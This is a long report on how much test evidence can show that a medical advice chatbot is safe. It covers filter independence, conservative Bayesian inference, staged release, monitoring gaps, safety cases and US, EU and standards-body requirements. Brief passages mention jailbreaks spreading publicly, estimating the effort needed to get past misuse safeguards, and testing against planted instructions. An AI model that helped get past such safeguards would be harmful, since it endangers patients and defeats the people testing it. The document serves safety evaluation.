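A safer design may also reduce the reliability any one component needs. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidance for the British nuclear industry under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Testing can demonstrate that level of reliability with about 30,000 failure-free cases. The plant then needs separate safety mechanisms to reduce the overall risk further.

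It is hard to show that two filters fail independently. If they do, and each misses 1 in 1,000 dangerous messages, both will miss the same message only one time in a million. But a test of 3,000 dangerous messages in which at least one filter catches every message shows only that the joint miss rate is below 1 in 1,000.

Butler and Finelli explain why a longer test is unlikely to show whether programs fail independently. In their example, several programs do the same job, and each fails about once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, two would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If the true rate of joint failure were a thousand times higher, once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would still have a 92% chance of finding no joint failures, and the engineers might wrongly take that as evidence of independence. Experiments can reveal strong dependence, as they have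 for independently written programs, but they can't rule out the weak dependence that would invalidate a claim about very rare failures.

A team that combines different safety barriers should therefore claim only as much reliability as testing them together supports, unless it has a physical reason to expect them to fail independently. For example, a nurse who phones every user with chest pain doesn't rely on the language model's reading of the message, but she does rely on the system that gives her the list of people to call.

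### The least favourable prior

Conservative Bayesian inference, a method from research on software reliability, combines test results with other evidence without requiring a complete prior. The team states only a belief it can defend, for example that it is 70% sure the assistant fails in at most 1 in 10,000 emergencies. Many priors fit that statement, and the analyst uses the one that gives the least support to the claim that serious failures are rare enough.

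Suppose the claim is that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The least favourable prior puts the 70% at exactly 1 in 10,000, where a good assistant is as likely as possible to have failed during the test. It puts the other 30% at 1 in 1,000, where an assistant that just misses the target is as likely as possible to have passed. After n clean cases, the probability that the claim is true is then

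0.7 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.7 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.3 × 0.999ⁿ)

With 1,000 clean cases, this is 85%. The number needed to reach 95% depends on the starting belief.

| Belief that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | Clean cases needed to be 95% sure that it is below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 70% | 2,329 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

The method protects against a prior whose shape favours the developer in a way that is easy to miss, such as the optimistic one in the earlier example. But with this starting belief, no number of clean cases would support a claim stricter than 1 in 10,000, because the team has given no reason to think the rate is any lower.

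Someone still has to justify the starting belief. In the last row, that belief is strong enough for the team to make its claim without running any tests. Two earlier successes would support a starting belief of 75% under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, but the team would have needed about 30,000 clean cases for each product to know that it failed in at most 1 in 10,000 cases. Conservative Bayesian inference is therefore most useful for showing a reviewer how much of a conclusion comes from the test and how much from the stated belief. The method also assumes that the test cases match real use and that the grader makes no mistakes.

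### Releasing in stages

If a team can't show in advance that a system is safe enough for millions of people, it can release the system to a few first. After N clean cases, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/N, so if the first stage of release covers another N emergencies, the expected number of dangerous replies is at most about three. If there are none, the team has 2N clean cases, and the next stage can cover 2N emergencies with the same limit on expected dangerous replies. As long as no dangerous replies occur, each stage can be twice as large as the last without raising that limit.

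Going from 1,000 clean cases to a million takes ten such doublings. With the uniform prior, the assistant has about an even chance of completing the first without a failure and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing all ten. The plan should therefore specify what happens after a failure, such as returning to the previous size while doctors review the case.

Kalra and Paddock recommend something similar for driverless cars, with pilot studies, scheduled safety reviews and rules that change as evidence accumulates. Waiting may also do harm. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) notes that cars released early might improve faster and save more lives overall, but public anger over a crash could stop the industry.

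The most serious objection is ethical, because people in the early stages face a risk that the developer hasn't yet measured, and some may be hurt so that later users are safer. They should at least know about the risk, and a nurse could check the assistant's replies before patients see them. But that stage would then test the assistant and the nurse together, and it wouldn't show how the assistant would perform alone unless the team recorded its replies before the nurse corrected them.

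Early users may also differ from later ones. A pilot that recruits volunteers from one hospital's app will miss people who rarely use apps, so its results may not hold for them, just as a car's record in Phoenix didn't predict its record in San Francisco. Keeping the pilot small also limits harm less when users attack the control, because a single user who finds a jailbreak can publish it.

### What monitoring adds and misses

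During a staged release, monitoring can reveal kinds of failure that no tester thought of, because a popular service has more conversations in a day than most test sets contain, with real users writing in their own words. But the developer learns about harm only if someone detects and reports it.

Suppose the assistant handles a million emergencies and gives dangerous replies in 1,000 of them. If 1 in 10 of those replies leads to an injury, 100 people are hurt. If 5% of the injured complain, the company receives five reports. A manager who estimated the injury rate from those reports would underestimate it by a factor of 20. People who die after reading a reassuring reply won't report it, and their families may never learn that they had asked the assistant.

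Even crash reporting, which has had decades to develop, misses a lot. IIHS estimates that about half of all crashes between human drivers, and a third of those with injuries, go unreported. US rules require companies to report their driverless cars' crashes but not their mileage. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily but its competitors don't, so outsiders can't calculate the competitors' crash rates. A chatbot's developer, by contrast, can count every conversation but seldom finds out who was hurt.

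Doctors who read a random sample of 3,000 of the emergency conversations can estimate the rate of dangerous replies whether or not anyone complained, but they still won't see what happened to the patients. Some outcomes also take time to appear. A missed stroke usually becomes obvious within days, but a missed sign of cancer may take a year, by which time the developer may have replaced the model twice. If each stage of the release lasted a month, the assistant could pass several stages before anyone discovered the first such harm. This makes it risky to postpone collecting evidence until after release, an option that the FDA has raised with its advisers.

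### Where a test result enters a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Waymo uses one to decide whether a version of its software may drive without a person at the wheel. The safety case describes the system, the validation methods and their results. Waymo then uses later crash data to check its judgment.

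For the advice assistant, the claim might be that a three-month pilot will cause fewer than one injury on average.

| Step | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot will include at most 2,000 emergencies | Hospital records and a cap on the number of users | Users who turn to the app more often than expected |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 will get a dangerous reply | 3,000 emergency cases with no failures | Unrepresentative cases or failures the grader missed |
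| At most 1 in 10 of those replies will cause an injury | Medical research | Patients who are sicker than those studied |
| The pilot will use the version that the team tested | A version number logged with every reply | An update by the company that supplies the model |

The expected number of injuries is at most 2,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/10, or 0.2. The test supplies only the 1/1,000 figure. The claim can be supported with 3,000 cases because it covers only one version at one hospital for three months.

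The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the test cases resemble the pilot's messages. Littlewood and Strigini describe a cautious way to allow for doubt about an assumption, which is to suppose that the system always fails if the assumption is false. If the team is 99% sure that its test cases resemble the pilot's messages, the chance of a dangerous reply to any one emergency is at most about 0.1% + 1%, or 1.1%, and the expected number of injuries rises to 2.2. Running ten times as many test cases would lower the 1.1% only to about 1%. The team would do better to spend the money checking its cases against real messages.

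That calculation is deliberately pessimistic, since an assistant tested on unrepresentative cases wouldn't fail every patient. The more common mistake is to leave such doubts out. Littlewood and Strigini complain that people who argue for very high reliability often combine different kinds of evidence informally and unconvincingly. Developers also have a reason to make a persuasive case for a product they want to release, so an independent reviewer should look for evidence that would undermine each step of the argument.

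When the danger comes from misuse, tests can estimate how much effort it takes to get past a model's safeguards, instead of how often they fail. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose testers make this estimate. The developer puts it into a quantitative model of how far the safeguards discourage misuse, and keeps updating the result after release. The estimate's usefulness depends on how closely the testers resemble real attackers. A case based only on the bounty programme for Anthropic's two-stage classifiers, for example, would have overstated the protection.

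## What evidence do regulators and standards ask for?

The safety case for the pilot relied on 3,000 clean emergency cases. No regulator or standard sets that number, or any other, for a medical chatbot. FDA's quality system rules bind device makers in the US, and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act binds some developers now and others from 2027 or 2028. The international standards, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and NIST's documents are voluntary in themselves. The most detailed description of how to test a generative medical device is an FDA discussion paper from August 2026, which has no legal force.

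### What already binds a US device maker

Most AI medical devices reached the US market through the 510(k) route. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the maker must show that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The maker of the advice assistant would have few products to compare it with. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, mentions UpDoc, which was cleared in December 2025, but describes it as a conversational layer around a fixed protocol.

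The duty to test comes from FDA's Quality Management System Regulation, which took effect on 2 February 2026 and incorporates ISO 13485, an otherwise voluntary international standard. The standard requires a manufacturer's verification and validation plans to state the methods, the acceptance criteria and, where appropriate, the statistical techniques and the reason for the sample size. The team would therefore have to justify using 3,000 cases, though another team could justify a smaller sample, such as 300.

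ISO 14971, the risk management standard, leaves even more to the manufacturer. It requires evidence that each risk control works, but doesn't set a sample size, a confidence level or an acceptable failure rate. One company could accept a failure rate under 5% based on 59 test cases with no failures, another could require a rate under 0.1% and run 2,995 cases with no failures, and both could be following the standard. Some freedom is unavoidable because the same standard covers tongue depressors and ventilators. But a hospital can't tell how often a chatbot fails from a statement that its maker followed ISO 14971.

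### Standards that do set numbers

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electronic and programmable systems, sets numerical targets for four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a protective function that has to act at most about once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, each level is a range of failure probabilities per demand. An informative annex gives the number of failure-free demands that would support a claim about existing software, and its figures follow the rule of three.

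| Level | Chance of failure per demand | Failure-free demands for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 30 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 300 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

Under the annex, these numbers apply only if the test inputs have the same distribution as real demands, the runs are independent, and the testers can detect every failure. A chatbot team would struggle to meet each of these conditions.

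Any SIL requires particular development methods as well as a low failure rate, so 3,000 cases without a failure are not enough to make the advice assistant "SIL 3". The standard requires these methods because it treats software faults as design errors to prevent rather than as random breakdowns. For functions in frequent use, the standard sets hourly targets, the weakest of which is a dangerous failure rate below 1 in 100,000 per hour. If the assistant handled 1,000 emergencies a day and failed in 1 of them, it would miss that target by a factor of about 4,000, even though 1 in 1,000 looks good in the table.

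Standards bodies have been cautious about extending these levels to AI. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, sorts AI components by how far existing safety standards can apply to them. It adds no failure-rate targets. In one of the designs it discusses, a conventional component supervises the AI. ISO/PAS 8800, also published in 2024, covers road vehicles and calls for an argument that the AI part meets safety requirements derived from the vehicle as a whole. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), which covers how an organisation manages AI, sets no performance level.

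Applying the numerical target to the whole safety function seems sensible to methodical engineers and is consistent with what testing can show. A modest chatbot and a nurse could together meet a target of 1 in 10,000 for the emergency service, provided the team tests the combination.

### Duties in the European Union

The AI Act became law in 2024, and its testing duties depend on the type of system. Developers of high-risk systems must test them before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined in advance to suit the intended purpose. Testing must show that the system performs consistently. Developers must also state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use and make the system resilient to attacks, including inputs designed to cause errors. The Act doesn't specify a threshold or the number of test runs. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply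 more detail.

These duties don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses on the Act's high-risk list, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The list includes systems for triaging emergency patients, so the earlier date could apply to the advice assistant. The 2024 Act put medical devices in the second group.

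The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those it classes as posing systemic risk, to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods and to conduct and document adversarial tests. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 calculations. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The required evaluations cover the model itself, so a hospital can't treat them as a test of a chatbot that another company has built on it.

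The general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. Its safety chapter calls for evaluations with internal validity (the result isn't an artefact of the test), external validity (the result carries over to real conditions) and reproducibility. Signatories also define risk levels in advance, with a safety margin, and use them to decide whether to proceed. The code is more specific than the Act about what counts as good evidence, but it lets developers decide what failure rate is acceptable for a safeguard.

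### NIST's advice on evaluation

NIST cannot require AI developers to pass a test, but its 2026 documents deal most directly with statistical uncertainty. Its January draft of practices for automated benchmark tests of language models advises evaluators to decide what to measure before they choose a benchmark, to quantify the uncertainty in the result and to limit their claims accordingly. A later NIST report on statistical models separates variation between questions from variation between repeated runs. Guidance from NIST's centre CAISI covers repeated and adaptive attacks on AI agents. None of these documents specifies a pass mark.

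### FDA's August 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026, FDA's device centre released *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a paper with 26 questions for the public. FDA says on its web page for the paper that it is neither draft nor final guidance. The paper doesn't change policy or set out the evidence FDA expects in applications, and it leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers.

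The paper places each function of a device on two scales, one for how independently it acts, from giving information to taking action without supervision, and one for how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. In examples reported by Innolitics, advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain is high risk, although both only give information. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make an instruction less directive. The advice assistant's emergency replies would therefore be near the high end, although nothing happens unless the user acts.

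*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the two scales with the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971. The match is only partial, because independence affects whether somebody catches a dangerous reply before it does harm, but not how often the assistant gives one.

FDA would test the final product as users receive it, with its instructions and filters, not the underlying model alone. The first stage is benchmarking, which is large-scale testing without patients. Innolitics lists ten elements, and a developer would choose among them based on the device's use and risk.

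| Group | Element | Examples of what to test |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising danger and escalating | Time to escalation, false reassurance, too little or too much escalation |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Adversarial prompts, planted instructions, drift in long conversations, needless refusals |
| Safety | Expressing uncertainty | False confidence, failure to defer to a clinician |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions |
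| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Follow-up questions, settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Clinical proficiency | Calculation | Doses by weight or kidney function, unit conversions |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Users' health literacy, coercive language |
| Generalisability | Robustness and reproducibility | Repeated runs, rewording, order of inputs |
| Generalisability | Performance across groups | Dialects, accents, literacy levels |
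| Agentic ability | Acting over several steps | Tool errors, human checks before irreversible actions |

A chatbot that sent every user to hospital would do badly on the first element. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists the harms that FDA associates with over-escalation: unnecessary care, pressure on resources, anxiety and, over time, loss of trust.

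According to Innolitics, the paper also calls for methods and acceptance criteria to be fixed in advance, and for adjudicators to be independent of both the device maker and the developer of the underlying model. The same requirement would apply to a language model used as an adjudicator. Independence would prevent some conflicts of interest, but the team would still need to measure the adjudicator's error rates.

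The second stage, clinical confirmation, could take five forms:

- a retrospective test on real patients' inputs
- shadow deployment, in which the device runs during real care but nobody sees its outputs
- conversations with actors trained to play patients
- clinicians' judgments of the device's performance on real cases
- a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial

The FDA suggests that not every device would need the last of these. Shadow deployment is attractive for the advice assistant because it uses current, real messages without exposing anyone to the replies, but it can't show what people would do after reading the replies.

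### The missing sample size

In its discussion paper, FDA asks how developers should choose sample sizes for clinical confirmation. Lenz expects sample size and statistical analysis to be the main difficulty. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the agency hasn't specified how much scrutiny each part of the risk grid would require. A developer can work out that the assistant is high risk, but not whether it would need 299 or 2,995 test cases without a failure.

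Innolitics proposes letting a validated model grade most of the outputs while people check a subset, for example 1,000 reports instead of 10,000. For a control that rarely fails, the saving in work would be much smaller than that. In the earlier example with a 0.5% failure rate, 10,000 model grades helped only about as much as 170 extra expert grades.

The acceptance criteria are just as unsettled. Lenz points out that they should follow from the requirements a manufacturer writes at the start of design, and that the paper doesn't discuss how to write such requirements for a product with variable outputs. For open-ended answers, FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician. Those are very different standards. If the median clinician would wrongly reassure 3% of emergency patients, an assistant with the same error rate would meet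 the median standard, even though the panel might have caught nearly all of those emergencies.

The documents compare as follows on the four practices that matter most for variable outputs.

| Document | Status | Uncertainty | Repeated runs | Adversarial tests | Criteria set beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13485, through FDA's regulation | Binding in the US since February 2026 | Statistical techniques where appropriate | Not specified | Not specified | Yes |
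| ISO 14971 | Voluntary | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Yes, for acceptable risk |
| IEC 61508 | Voluntary | Confidence levels in an annex | Counts separate demands | Threat analysis if attack is foreseeable | Yes, numerical |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Probabilistic thresholds | Consistency, but no number of runs | Resilience to attack | Yes |
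| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Binding since August 2025 | Not specified | Not specified | Yes | Not specified |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, July 2025 | Valid, rigorous evaluations | Reproducibility, but no number of runs | Yes | Yes, as risk levels |
| NIST's evaluation documents | Voluntary, 2026 | Yes | Yes | In CAISI's guidance on agents | Objectives first, no pass mark |
| FDA discussion paper | Discussion only, August 2026 | Sample size left open | Yes | Yes | Yes |

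### Less evidence before release, more afterwards?

The most disputed idea in the FDA paper is that the agency might accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the maker monitored it more closely after release. The maker could repeat the benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, or watch for gradual changes in performance.

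The paper drew more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to *GenAI*, a report from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS). The comments came from patients, providers and device companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

Innolitics, which takes the manufacturers' side, has argued since 2024 that FDA could accept less evidence before release in exchange for monitoring afterward, a change that would also help its clients. In its view, a study before release covers only one version and one test population, and a company has to pay for it before earning anything, so some companies could go bankrupt first. Monitoring continues through later updates and can find failures that nobody predicted.

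The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers, warns against large jumps in requirements between risk categories in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). Companies might then design products to avoid the higher category instead of to reduce the danger. The Chamber wants requirements to rise gradually with risk, and tests of specific tasks instead of general "competency". It also objects to treating a product as riskier just because patients use it. That objection is weaker for the advice assistant, whose users usually can't check its medical advice and may have no clinician to ask.

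Clinicians have reason to fear that they will be held responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups want FDA to place that responsibility on technology companies, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. Before the August paper, the American Hospital Association had already argued that bias, invented facts and drift all require measurement after deployment, and that adverse event reports should capture problems specific to AI, according to 24x7 Magazine.

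ECRI (2026), a patient-safety nonprofit that tests medical devices, makes a related argument. It warns that a device can do well in studies before release and then behave differently in another hospital, with different patients or workflows. Its executives said this when announcing a monitoring contract with the FDA, not in response to the paper. Their warning supports adding monitoring, but it doesn't show that monitoring can replace the earlier tests.

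Suppose the assistant will handle 10,000 emergencies in its first month. A developer with 59 clean cases can rule out a failure rate above 5%, which still allows up to 500 dangerous replies. With 2,995 clean cases, the limit would be 10 dangerous replies. If the true failure rate were 1%, clinicians who then read 300 random emergency conversations would have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, but about 100 people would have received a dangerous reply by the end of the month.

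The same review could also detect failures introduced after the earlier test. If the supplier updated the model in the second month and the failure rate rose to 5%, 300 conversations would contain about 15 failures, while the earlier test's 2,995 cases without a failure would be evidence about a version no longer in use. So the trade is reasonable for questions about poison ivy, where a wrong answer does little harm before someone corrects it. For strokes and heart attacks, the developer needs both kinds of evidence.

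FDA may not make the trade. Lenz recalls that its device centre suggested a similar one in earlier guidance but has been reluctant to make it in practice. She thinks that the proposed tests before release fit within existing processes, but that the monitoring might need new legal powers. Current rules require new verification when a manufacturer changes the design, but a generative product's performance can drift without a distinct change. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026) goes further, concluding that the whole approach would almost certainly require changes to the law.

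Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the head of FDA's digital health centre intends to produce formal guidance, both general and on specific topics. Covington warns that this could take months or years. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026) describes a Senate discussion draft, open for comment until 1 December 2026, that would let FDA evaluate software changes on a rolling basis.

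FDA has begun to pay for monitoring. Under a contract announced on 3 December 2026, ECRI will analyse 12 months of data on AI devices in US hospitals, test some devices itself and publish the results. The project covers AI-enabled devices in general, of which FDA has authorised more than 1,600. Because the data will come from hospitals, they may be of little use for assessing an app that people use at home to decide whether to go to hospital.
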